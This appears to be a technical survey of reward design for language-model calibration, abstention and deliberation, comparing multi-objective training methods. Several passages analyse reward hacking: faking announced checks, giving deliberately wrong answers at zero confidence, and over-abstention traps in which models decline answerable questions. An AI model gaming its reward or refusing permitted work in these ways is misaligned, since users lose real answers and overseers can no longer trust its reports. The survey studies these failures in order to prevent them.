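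One part of Ding and colleagues' calibration reward should have no effect. It is a bonus for lowering the group's ECE, and every response in the group receives the same bonus, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Yet they report that calibration got worse without it. Their code may differ from the published formula, or the change may be due to chance.

Other methods combine fewer of the traits. *Double-Calibration* (2026) combines a calibration reward with a reward for the quality of the model's inferences, which is a form of deliberation reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains calibration using the model's confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards correct answers, justified abstentions and helpful clarifications. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards correctness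 and two kinds of calibration, with the most weight on whether the model's stated confidence matches its own uncertainty.

Results for pairs of rewards can reveal an interaction and sometimes explain it, but they don't reliably predict what a third reward will do. In the threshold example, the effects are nearly additive. The Brier score alone raises the threshold by 0.118 and the length penalty alone by 0.05, while together they raise it by 0.162.

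In real training, the effect of adding a reward is less predictable and can depend on the algorithm. Liu and colleagues trained a programming model to pass tests and keep its responses short, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With GRPO, the third reward raised the pass rate on three of four test sets, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and lowered it by 0.7 points on the other. With GDPO, it lowered the pass rate on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points.

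Abstention could have a larger effect on the other two traits, because a model learns those traits from its answers and gives none when it abstains. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with an abstention reward was less well calibrated than one trained with RLCR, and they warn that such a model may stop attempting hard questions. A deliberation reward might counteract this by keeping the model working on hard questions, or it might only make the model write more before it abstains.

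A developer could test how the calibration, humility and deliberation rewards interact by starting from a correctness reward and training a model with every combination of the three, including none, which takes eight runs. Training each combination three times to estimate the noise would take 24 runs.

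## Can multi-objective methods remove the conflict?

Multi-objective methods replace a fixed weighted sum of rewards, or adjust its weights automatically. Some reduce the computation needed to choose among trade-offs that weighted sums can already reach. A more useful method would improve one trait without the loss in another that a weighted sum would cause. Most of the evidence is for reduced computation and comes from preference objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but researchers have also tested a few methods on calibration and abstention.

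### What a weighted sum can miss

Suppose a developer has trained four models. The last two columns give a weighted average of accuracy and a calibration score (100 minus 100 times the ECE).

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Dominated? | Score, half the weight on accuracy | Score, 70% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.20 | No | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| B | 64% | 0.14 | No | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| C | 60% | 0.04 | No | 78.0 | 70.8 |
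| D | 62% | 0.16 | Yes, by B | 73.0 | 68.6 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. No model dominates A, B or C, so they form the Pareto front.

No weighting makes B the best model. A scores higher than B when accuracy has more than half the weight, and C scores higher than B when accuracy has less than 71%. B sits in a dent in the Pareto front, below the straight line from A to C. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a weighted sum finds only points where a straight line or flat surface can touch the front from outside, so it misses any point in a dent.

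The developer can beat B on both measures by sending each question to A or C at random, which gives an accuracy of 65% and an ECE of at most 0.12. That bound is the average of the two models' ECEs, 0.20 and 0.04. The actual ECE can be lower because one model's overconfidence can cancel the other's underconfidence. B is therefore useful only if the developer can't mix the models.

A language model samples its responses, so in principle a single model could imitate any mixture of models, and the Pareto front for average rewards would then have no dents. A dent in practice reflects the limits of the model or its training, not a conflict between the goals. Experiments would have to show whether real dents are large enough to matter.

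The true front is also unknown. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that a better starting model, algorithm or dataset could improve every point on it. The practical test is whether a method beats weighted sums that start from the same model and use the same data.

### Averaging separately trained models

To offer users several trade-offs with weighted sums, a developer has to train a separate model for each set of weights. Rewarded Soups, the method that Rame and colleagues introduced, needs only one training run per reward:

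1. Train one copy of the same starting model on each reward.
2. Average the copies' parameters in some proportion, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other.
3. Try several proportions on validation questions and keep the best one for the user's preferences.

Unlike mixing models, averaging their parameters creates one new model, whose behavior may not lie between that of the originals. The method assumes that the new model scores at least as well on each reward as a mixture would. Rame and colleagues prove that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the copies stay close together.

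In a test of Rewarded Soups, researchers trained LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta, to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front, the best trade-offs it reached between the two rewards, and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for Rewarded Soups and 0.340 for weighted sums. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. Rewarded Soups reached roughly the same front with far less training, but did not move it outward.

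The recipe doesn't suit a calibration reward, because its first step would train one copy of the model on calibration alone. A model trained only on the Brier score may answer almost nothing, and averaging it with a good model is unlikely to help. A developer could instead average an RLVR model with an RLCR model, since both are rewarded for correct answers.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did test how averaging affects calibration, but they averaged each model's original pretrained version with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. Instruction tuning had badly damaged calibration. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, it raised Gemma-3-12B's ECE from 0.02 to 0.53 and lowered its accuracy from 42.4% to 39.8%.

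For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, the best averages of the pretrained and instruction-tuned models were over 4 points more accurate than the instruction-tuned models, and also more accurate than the pretrained ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, an average that was 70% instruction-tuned raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from the instruction-tuned model's 29.1% to 33.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.320 to 0.065. GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the accuracy gain could be noise, but the drop in ECE is much too large to be noise.

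Averaging therefore moved the front outward compared with the two original models. But Hu and colleagues did not compare averaging with training on a calibration reward, and they have no formal theory of why an averaged model can be more accurate than both of the originals. Averaging also undid some of the benefits of instruction tuning, with toxicity increasing as the pretrained model's share grew.

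*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of averaging by comparing it with a training method that targets calibration directly. The baseline, STaR, trains a model to imitate its own correct solutions to math problems. The EpiCaR method also uses all the model's solutions, right and wrong, to train it to say whether each one is correct.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: accuracy / ECE | Qwen3-8B: accuracy / ECE |
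|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.7% / 0.093 | 45.9% / 0.196 |
| STaR | 43.2% / 0.273 | 49.5% / 0.179 |
| STaR averaged with the starting model | 42.6% / 0.240 | 48.1% / 0.190 |
| EpiCaR | 43.5% / 0.137 | 49.8% / 0.131 |

Averaging can restore calibration only if one of the averaged models is well calibrated. The 8-billion-parameter starting model was slightly worse calibrated than the STaR model, so averaging the two made both accuracy and calibration worse. EpiCaR did better because it learned from the wrong solutions that STaR discards. But it failed on the smallest models. Qwen3-1.7B's ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.297, and Yeom and colleagues suggest that the method needs a model with enough reasoning capacity.

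### Preference optimization with a margin

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning, by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several objectives. Their method, MODPO, takes pairs labeled for one objective and uses a reward model for the other. For each pair, it minimizes −log σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and

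z = (β/w)Δ − ((1 − w)/w)m.

Here w is the weight on the labeled objective and Δ is how much training has increased the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The margin m is how much better the preferred response scores on the other objective, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point.

Suppose the pairs are labeled for helpfulness, the other objective is harmlessness and w is 0.5. At the start of training, Δ is 0, so z = −m and the push towards the more helpful response is proportional to σ(m). If the two responses are equally harmless, σ(m) is 0.5. It rises to 0.88 if the more helpful response also scores 2 points higher on harmlessness, and falls to 0.12 if it scores 2 points lower.

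In theory, MODPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, so it selects a point on the same front. Its main advantage is that it uses less compute. Training one model to be helpful and harmless took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. The resulting front was at least as good, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be harmless simply by refusing.

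The MODPO paper reports no tests on mathematical reasoning, and the method would be awkward to use for calibration because it learns from a fixed set of responses. Any confidence levels in those responses would reflect the accuracy of the model that wrote them, and would become out of date as the trained model improves. Reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring new responses throughout training. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for several objectives at once and estimates a separate advantage for each, but these objectives are again human preferences.

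### One model that takes the trade-off as an instruction

A developer can also train one model on many trade-offs and state the desired one in the prompt. He et al. did this for abstention. The prompt gives a target accuracy p, and the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 at a target of 50%, as in the ternary reward, and 9 at a target of 90%. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above p.

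Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method with the same reward, failed to make a model respond to the target, and its developers attributed the failure to noise from training on so many targets. He et al. succeeded by leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

But the large penalties at high targets then dominate training. Multiplying all three rewards by 1 − p fixes this without changing the threshold. At a target of 90%, a right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. When He and colleagues used these smaller rewards from the start, the model again failed to distinguish the targets during training, so they phased them in gradually.

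With Qwen3-4B, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer rose from about 68% to 81% as the target rose from 10% to 90%, so setting a target does not guarantee that the model meets it. The method did worst on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where the model got only 4.75% right when the target was zero. Averaged over all the targets, its accuracy there fell 38 points short of the target, compared with 39 for a model trained on the plain reward. The method produced fewer wrong answers, but the answers the model did give were hardly more reliable.

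He and colleagues also compared their method with RLCR plus a rule that withholds answers below a confidence cutoff. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the two had similar error rates at the same coverage. Stating the target in the prompt therefore mostly selects a point on the front that RLCR already reaches. It could also make the model more cautious than RLCR could, and it gives finer control. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10%, so moving the cutoff from 0.81 to 0.89 would change nothing.

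The ability to abstain had little effect on accuracy. With the target set to zero, the smaller model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% with the plain reward. The larger model got 64.1%, compared with 64.0%.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

A constraint replaces the weight on an objective with a limit. If the developer wants the most accurate model with an ECE of at most 0.15, the right choice from the table of four models is B, which no weighted sum can select.

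In practice, training usually enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. It maximizes the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit, raising λ while the cost is too high and lowering it otherwise. Dai and colleagues used this method to limit harm in *Safe RLHF*. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies it to DPO and shows λ rising until the model meets the limit, then falling. A looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, so the choice of limit determines the point on the Pareto front.

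At any fixed λ, enforcing a constraint is equivalent to optimizing a weighted sum. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this for a constraint on reasoning, where the limit only adds a constant to the reward. Model B is therefore still not the best at any value of λ. If λ is low, A is best and exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ is high enough, C is best and is well within the limit, so λ falls again. Training could alternate between A and C, although a model that changes in small steps might settle somewhere between them.

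Adjusting λ can still help training get closer to the front, as it did in *Safe RLHF*, but that result covers only helpfulness and harmlessness.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar idea to stop search agents from abstaining too much. It first estimates how likely the model is to answer each training question correctly, then uses these estimates to calculate an expected abstention rate for each batch. If the expected rate is 40% and the model abstains on 55% of the batch, the reward for abstaining falls. This counters the drift towards abstaining, but it controls only how many questions the model declines, so a model could meet the expected rate by declining the wrong ones. The estimates are also made before this stage of training, so they become too pessimistic as the model learns.

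Calibration is harder to constrain. In a small batch, each confidence bin contains few answers, so even a perfectly calibrated model appears to have a substantial ECE. The Brier score is easier to estimate, but a model that reports its confidence honestly may be unable to meet the limit. If half its answers are right and its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones, its best possible Brier score is 0.25. With a limit of 0.10, λ would keep rising until wrong answers received more reward than right ones when confidence was low.

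### Changing the gradients

Gradient methods compute a separate gradient for each reward and change how they combine. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, acts only when two gradients have a negative inner product. As *MCPDisCo* (2026) sets out for tool-using agents, it replaces the first gradient, g₁, with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂,

which removes the part that opposes g₂. It changes g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁, and adds the results.

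MGDA, introduced by Désidéri in 2012, finds the shortest weighted average of the objectives' gradients. A small step in that direction doesn't make any objective worse.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The accuracy gradient is (1, 0) and the calibration gradient is (−3, 4), which is five times as long. The last two columns show how fast each objective improves as the model starts to move in the given direction.

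| Method | Update | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −2.00 | +22.00 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | +0.64 | +16.00 |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.50 | +0.50 |

The plain sum lowers accuracy because the calibration gradient is much longer than the accuracy gradient. PCGrad improves both objectives, but it improves calibration 25 times as fast as accuracy. This factor is the square of the ratio of the gradients' lengths. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026) proves that PCGrad has this bias for any two conflicting gradients. If the gradients had the same length, PCGrad would only take a longer step in the same direction as the plain sum. MGDA improves both objectives equally here.

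PCGrad also does nothing when gradients don't conflict. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found that two objectives for a model that handles images and text had nearly perpendicular gradients of very different lengths. PCGrad then gave almost the same update as the plain sum and left the imbalance in place. The same could happen with calibration, because Ma and colleagues' proof that its gradient conflicts with the accuracy gradient is flawed. A developer should therefore measure the inner product of the two gradients before trying to correct a conflict.

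Some rewards do conflict persistently. *ACE-SQL* (2026) trained one model both to find the relevant parts of a database and to write queries for it. Without PCGrad, the gradients for the two tasks often opposed each other throughout training. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the conflict between chat and math training varied a lot between parts of the network. Correcting the whole gradient at once can be too conservative, so the paper applies PCGrad to each part separately.

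*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026), which proposes an alternative that needs less computation, says these methods often double or triple the computation needed for training. Their guarantees are also only local. *MCPDisCo* warns that removing the conflict doesn't ensure steady improvement when training takes realistically sized steps based on noisy estimates.

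*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) adapts MGDA to language models without the heavy computation that full gradients require. Its algorithm, PAMA, provably converges to a point where no small change improves every objective at once, but the model can still perform badly at such a point. When Lu and colleagues re-implemented PAMA and trained Qwen3-8B to be accurate, concise and clear on math problems, its accuracy was only 36%, compared with 83% to 84% for fixed weights. The original code was not available, so their version may have caused the low accuracy. But MGDA itself could also produce failures like this, because if one reward has a gradient of zero, the shortest weighted average of the gradients is also zero, and training stops on every objective. A humility reward would have this effect if the model never abstained, because GRPO would have no abstentions to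 reinforce.

Lu and colleagues' method uses gradients to adjust the weights, favoring objectives whose gradients are large and point in similar directions to the others. It matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6%, and shortened responses from at least 831 tokens to 650. This improved the trade-off between accuracy and response length, though length doesn't measure the quality of reasoning. The method gained little on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which shorter responses consistently lowered accuracy. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models lacked the capacity to learn both objectives or had already reached their limit in pretraining.

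PCGrad and MGDA can improve an objective that a larger gradient would otherwise overwhelm, which may bring a model closer to the Pareto front, but they don't let the developer choose where on the front it ends up. Once two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both entirely and the model stops changing.

### Why none of them can repair a bad reward

Shen and colleagues show that the standard reinforcement learning algorithms for language models all maximize the average reward of the model's responses. Multi-objective methods use several rewards, but those rewards are still the only information they use about how good a response is.

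Suppose a judge gives 0.8 for deliberation both to a response that checks its answer and to one that only announces a check, and the two get the same scores for correctness and calibration. Any weighting of these scores gives the two responses the same total. A constraint on the scores treats them the same, and a gradient method has no basis in the scores for reinforcing one more than the other. Announcing a check takes fewer words and is easier than doing one, so the model may well learn to announce checks without doing them.

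Ranking responses by Pareto dominance instead of adding up their scores doesn't help either. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes ranking in place of a fixed weighted sum. Suppose a developer ranked responses purely by dominance, with correctness and the Brier score as the two objectives. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has a perfect Brier score, so a right answer with 90% confidence would not dominate it. Both would be on the Pareto front, even though the wrong answer is useless.

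Rame and colleagues claim that Rewarded Soups reduces the harm from badly specified rewards. They prove that if the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front, and what the user wants is a weighted sum of the rewards, then some average is the best model for that user. This helps when the developer has the right rewards but doesn't know how much each one matters. It doesn't help if the rewards for deliberation are length and the number of reflective phrases, because no weighting of length and phrase count can measure whether a check found an error.

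A constraint can limit the damage from such a reward, for example by capping the length of the reasoning. To fix the reward, the developer needs new information, such as whether the model corrects a mistake planted in its reasoning.

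## Which conflicts are intrinsic and which come from the proxies?

A conflict between two goals is intrinsic if even an ideally trained model would have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Calibration and accuracy don't conflict in this way. Abstaining does lose some right answers, but it is a bad trade only if losing them is worse than making the errors it prevents. When a training run gives up more of a goal than it has to, the cause may be the reward, the training algorithm, the size of the model or a disagreement about what people want, and each of these has its own test.

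| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The goals can't both be met | Work out what a model that knew its exact chance of being right would do | It would still have to give up some of one goal |
| Faulty reward | Change the reward, and keep the model and algorithm | The loss disappears |
| Training algorithm | Change the algorithm, and keep the model and reward | The same model earns more of the same reward |
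| Limited capacity | Use a larger model, give each goal its own parameters, or train a separate model for each goal | The loss shrinks |
| Disagreement about what is wanted | State the stakes, or ask raters about each goal separately | Much of the apparent conflict disappears |

The tests can overlap. For example, giving each goal its own parameters adds capacity and also stops noisy updates for one goal from disturbing the other. If the loss shrinks, a developer needs to try a larger model with shared parameters to find out which change helped.

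### Calibration and accuracy can both be had

Calibration can improve without making answers worse. Suppose a trained model states 90% confidence in 1,000 answers and 600 of them are right. If the developer replaces "90%" with "60%" wherever it appears, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 30 percentage points to zero, and the answers stay the same. This recalibration requires a set of questions with known answers, and the correction may not suit other kinds of question. It also doesn't help distinguish the 600 right answers from the 400 wrong ones.

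Ma and colleagues nevertheless treat the conflict between the accuracy and calibration gradients as fundamental. Their proof leaves out a term, but their view doesn't depend entirely on the proof. Developers train finite models in noisy steps, and RLCR lowered the math accuracy of Ma's main model by about four points. If every practical method reduced accuracy by a similar amount, developers would still face the conflict, even though an ideal model could avoid it.

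Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's best policy is both accurate and calibrated, which supports the opposite view. So does Ni and colleagues' separate confidence network, which can't affect the model's answers. The network also lets developers avoid the loss in practice, at least if they don't need the model itself to state its confidence. The "fundamental" view is then left only as a claim about training both skills in the same parameters. A shortage of capacity doesn't obviously explain the loss in that case, since the loss was no smaller in Ma's 14-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one.

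Some losses in accuracy come from the reward alone. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* tests RLCR with the weight on its Brier score doubled. An honest model with a chance p of being right then gets an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p). This is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which gets zero, scores higher. On the easier problems in one math collection, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 53% after training on correctness alone, 51% with RLCR's usual weight, and 0% with the doubled weight.

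Doubling the weight barely changed accuracy on a second set of math problems. A model may never learn to exploit the loophole, so a normal accuracy score doesn't prove that a reward is sound.

### Abstaining costs right answers

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 30% chance of being right on each. Declining them all avoids 70 errors and loses 30 right answers. No reward or algorithm can keep the 30 and drop the 70, because a model that could tell them apart wouldn't have a 30% chance on every question. Answering is better only if an error does less than 30/70, or about 43%, as much harm as a right answer does good.

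Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, build this choice into the score. They set a threshold t and use the same scores as He and colleagues: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

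which is positive only when p is above t. At a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points. Giving 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues prefer to put it to models that way because it is simpler to understand.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Guessing the elevator's limit too high is also worse than guessing it too low, and a single penalty for all errors doesn't reflect that difference.

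In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method called Reinforced Hesitation to train separate models with different error penalties. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error loses a fixed amount. The table shows their results for Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. The last three columns give each model's calculated score per 100 problems for error penalties of 0, 1 and 10.

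| Error cost in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Each of these models performs best at the error penalty it was trained with, but across all five penalties tested, the matching model came first for only three. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 loses about seven right answers for every error avoided. That would be a bad trade for homework help, but it is worthwhile when an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

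Abstaining unavoidably loses some right answers when a model gives only a single response, but extra computation can recover many of them. Mohamadi and colleagues passed each declined problem to successively less cautious models, ending with one that always answers. They got 90.0% of the MATH problems right, slightly more than the always-answering model did alone, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

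In their logic puzzle experiments, Qwen3-1.7B trained with an error penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything, which scores 0. The model trained with a penalty of 10 would have scored 0.56 per puzzle under the higher penalty. Both models have the same size and design, so always abstaining wasn't the best available policy, and neither the goals nor a lack of capacity can explain it. Training failed to find a better policy that the reward would have favored. The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly had the same problem, abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300.

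### RLCR as an average over thresholds

Kalai's scheme requires someone to choose a threshold, but a developer often doesn't know the stakes in advance. Suppose instead that the model always answers and states a confidence q, and a user with threshold t sees the answer only if q is at least t. The developer can then average the score over all the thresholds users might have.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show that one such average is exactly the RLCR reward. In terms of Kalai's scores, the weight on each threshold has to be 2(1 − t), which adds up to 1 over the range from 0 to 1. The calculation has three steps:

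1. For thresholds above q, the user doesn't see the answer and the score is 0. Only thresholds from 0 to q count.
2. A right answer scores 1 at each of these thresholds, so its average is ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q², which equals 1 − (1 − q)².
3. A wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Multiplying by the weight cancels the 1 − t, so its average is −∫₀^q 2t dt = −q².

These are the two RLCR rewards, 1 minus the Brier score for a right answer and 0 minus the Brier score for a wrong one. At 60% confidence they are 0.84 and −0.36. A reward for calibrated confidence can therefore be the same as a reward for abstaining at the right time when the model doesn't yet know who will read its answer.

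Weighting Kalai's scores by 2(1 − t) gives 2(1 − t) for a right answer and −2t for a wrong one, so a right answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one at every threshold. RLCR applies this same 2-point difference to every threshold and treats all thresholds as equally common. It offers so little for improving an answer at 10% confidence because only the tenth of users with thresholds below 10% would see that answer.

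According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, any weight that is positive at every threshold makes honest confidence and best effort the optimal policy, as long as the sums are finite. For example, weighting all thresholds equally on Kalai's original scale gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Almost all of the extra penalty falls on errors made with near certainty, which suits users who can't tolerate such errors.

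That reward is sound in theory, but it did badly in one training run. Qwen2.5-3B scored 33% on math problems with this reward, compared with 51% with RLCR, though the drop was small on the other three datasets. A likely reason for the low math score is that being right at 10% confidence gains only 0.11, about half as much as under RLCR, so the model had less incentive to work on problems it usually got wrong.

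### What stating the stakes can resolve

A model can also seem less able than it is because it hasn't been told whether to guess. Kalai and colleagues tested this with four commercial models from 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They compared the models' ordinary answers with their answers under a simple safeguard against false claims, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the number without the safeguard, then the number with it.

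| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Accuracy, told that errors are free | Score, told the reward for abstaining (errors cost 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered accuracy when the question didn't mention scoring and raised the score when it did. Kalai and colleagues conclude that with stated scoring, accuracy is "no longer at odds with humility". The middle column supports this less than it seems to, because the safeguard worked differently there. When errors carried no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.

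Without the safeguard, telling Claude to guess raised its accuracy by nine points, so in the ordinary setting it had been withholding answers that would have been right. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would have scored Claude as if it didn't know them.

Stating the stakes makes clear what the user wants, but the model still has to learn to act on it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points per error on grade-school math, medical and graduate-level science questions. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more at higher thresholds, but when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have scored higher by always abstaining.

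### Too small a model, or the wrong algorithm?

Wu and colleagues first tried to teach this directly with Explicit Risk Thresholding, but the model failed to respond to a requested accuracy and declined too many questions when errors were free. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model on several error penalties. It became only slightly more cautious as the stated penalty rose, and it did worse than their separately trained models.

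Limited capacity wasn't what held the original method back, although it could produce this pattern if one set of parameters can't hold several policies at once. He and colleagues got a model of the same size to respond by leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and rescaling the rewards.

The division in GRPO could still explain part of the gap that Mohamadi and colleagues found. They used a version of GRPO without the division for their logic puzzles. If they did the same for the model with stated penalties, the division can't be the cause, though errors with a 10-point penalty may have outweighed the signal from errors with a 1-point penalty. Settling this would require training both the single model and the separate models with the same corrected algorithm.

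Arora and colleagues also trained one model for several levels of caution. Their method, GracefulRL, applies to any task with a safe fallback, such as abstaining, restoring a database or handing the job to another model. A success earns 1, an error earns 0 and a fallback earns c, a value in between. Under this reward, ordinary algorithms can fall into the abstention trap. GracefulRL keeps the order of preference but changes what training maximizes, to

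(1 − c) log P(success) + c log P(no error).

The logarithm of a probability drops without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that almost never succeeds has a strong incentive to recover. In practice, it works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a checker labels each one a success, a fallback or an error.
2. The successes share a credit of 1 − c equally. A lone success gets all of it, while each of four successes gets a quarter.
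3. The successes and fallbacks together share a credit of c. Errors get nothing.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average credit and reinforces the attempts that are above it.

The model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is a fallback, so the method relies on groups large enough to include an occasional success. Arora and colleagues found that more attempts per task helped, especially when c was high.

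In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on math with a reward of c = 0.4 for abstaining. An ordinary algorithm made it abstain on every problem, which earns an average reward of 0.40. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%, which earns an average of 0.44. Abstaining on everything was therefore a failure of the ordinary algorithm, even measured by the reward it was trained to maximize.

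The most striking result came from the larger model, which has four billion parameters. Its error rate on AIME was 79.1% when it was told to attempt every problem and 8.9% at the most cautious setting (c = 0.8), while it lost only 3.1 percentage points of right answers. This is a far better trade than the 70 errors for 30 right answers in the earlier example, because the model could usually identify the problems it could not solve.

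By the original reward, however, that cautious model isn't optimal, because its AIME results score at most 0.76 per problem and abstaining on every problem would score 0.80. The changed objective makes this outcome likely. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and c is 0.8, always abstaining maximizes the original reward, but attempting the problem 22% of the time maximizes the new objective. Many developers would probably prefer a model that solves some hard problems to one that always abstains. If so, 0.8 overstated how much they valued an abstention, and part of the new algorithm's apparent improvement comes from an objective that better matches what they wanted.

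Sometimes rewarding fallbacks does not reduce successes. In Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, stopping without hitting a mine counts as a fallback. A model trained for success alone won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With GracefulRL and c = 0.5, the model won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that safer play led to positions that were easier to win. The gain depended on the value of c, since the model won 66.0% with c = 0.25.

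### Does deliberation need its own reward?

If one reward can serve both calibration and humility, it may serve deliberation as well. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and can check its answer before replying. Half the time, the check supports the answer and its chance of being right rises to 90%. Otherwise the chance falls to 10%. To isolate the value of checking, assume that the model never finds a better answer. The table gives its average reward, with the ternary reward letting it abstain:

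| Behavior | Plain reward | Ternary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check, states 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Real check, states 90% or 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Announces a check without doing one, states 90% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Under the plain reward, a check that doesn't change the answer earns nothing. Under the other two rewards, it increases the reward because it helps the model learn when its answer may be wrong. RLCR also penalizes announcing a check without doing it, which a bonus for reflective phrases would reward. In this example, deliberation needs no separate reward because it already serves the same objective.

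There is some sign of this in practice. Arora and colleagues rewarded only outcomes, yet their model sometimes explained its abstentions by writing that it couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake in its derivation. In similar situations, a model trained without a fallback reward wrote that it would guess. Arora and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't test whether the stated reasons caused the decisions. Models also learn good checks slowly from outcome rewards, because every token in a response gets the same credit. Rewarding individual steps might speed up learning, even if an ideal model wouldn't need it.

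All of this depends on being able to check the answer. When Wu and colleagues tried to train confidence in the separate claims within a solution, they had no labels for single claims, and it wasn't clear what the labels should be. For example, a step that correctly spots an earlier mistake is right, but it makes a successful solution less likely. They left out the private reasoning, asked the model for its confidence in each step of the final solution, and trained that confidence using only whether the final answer was right.

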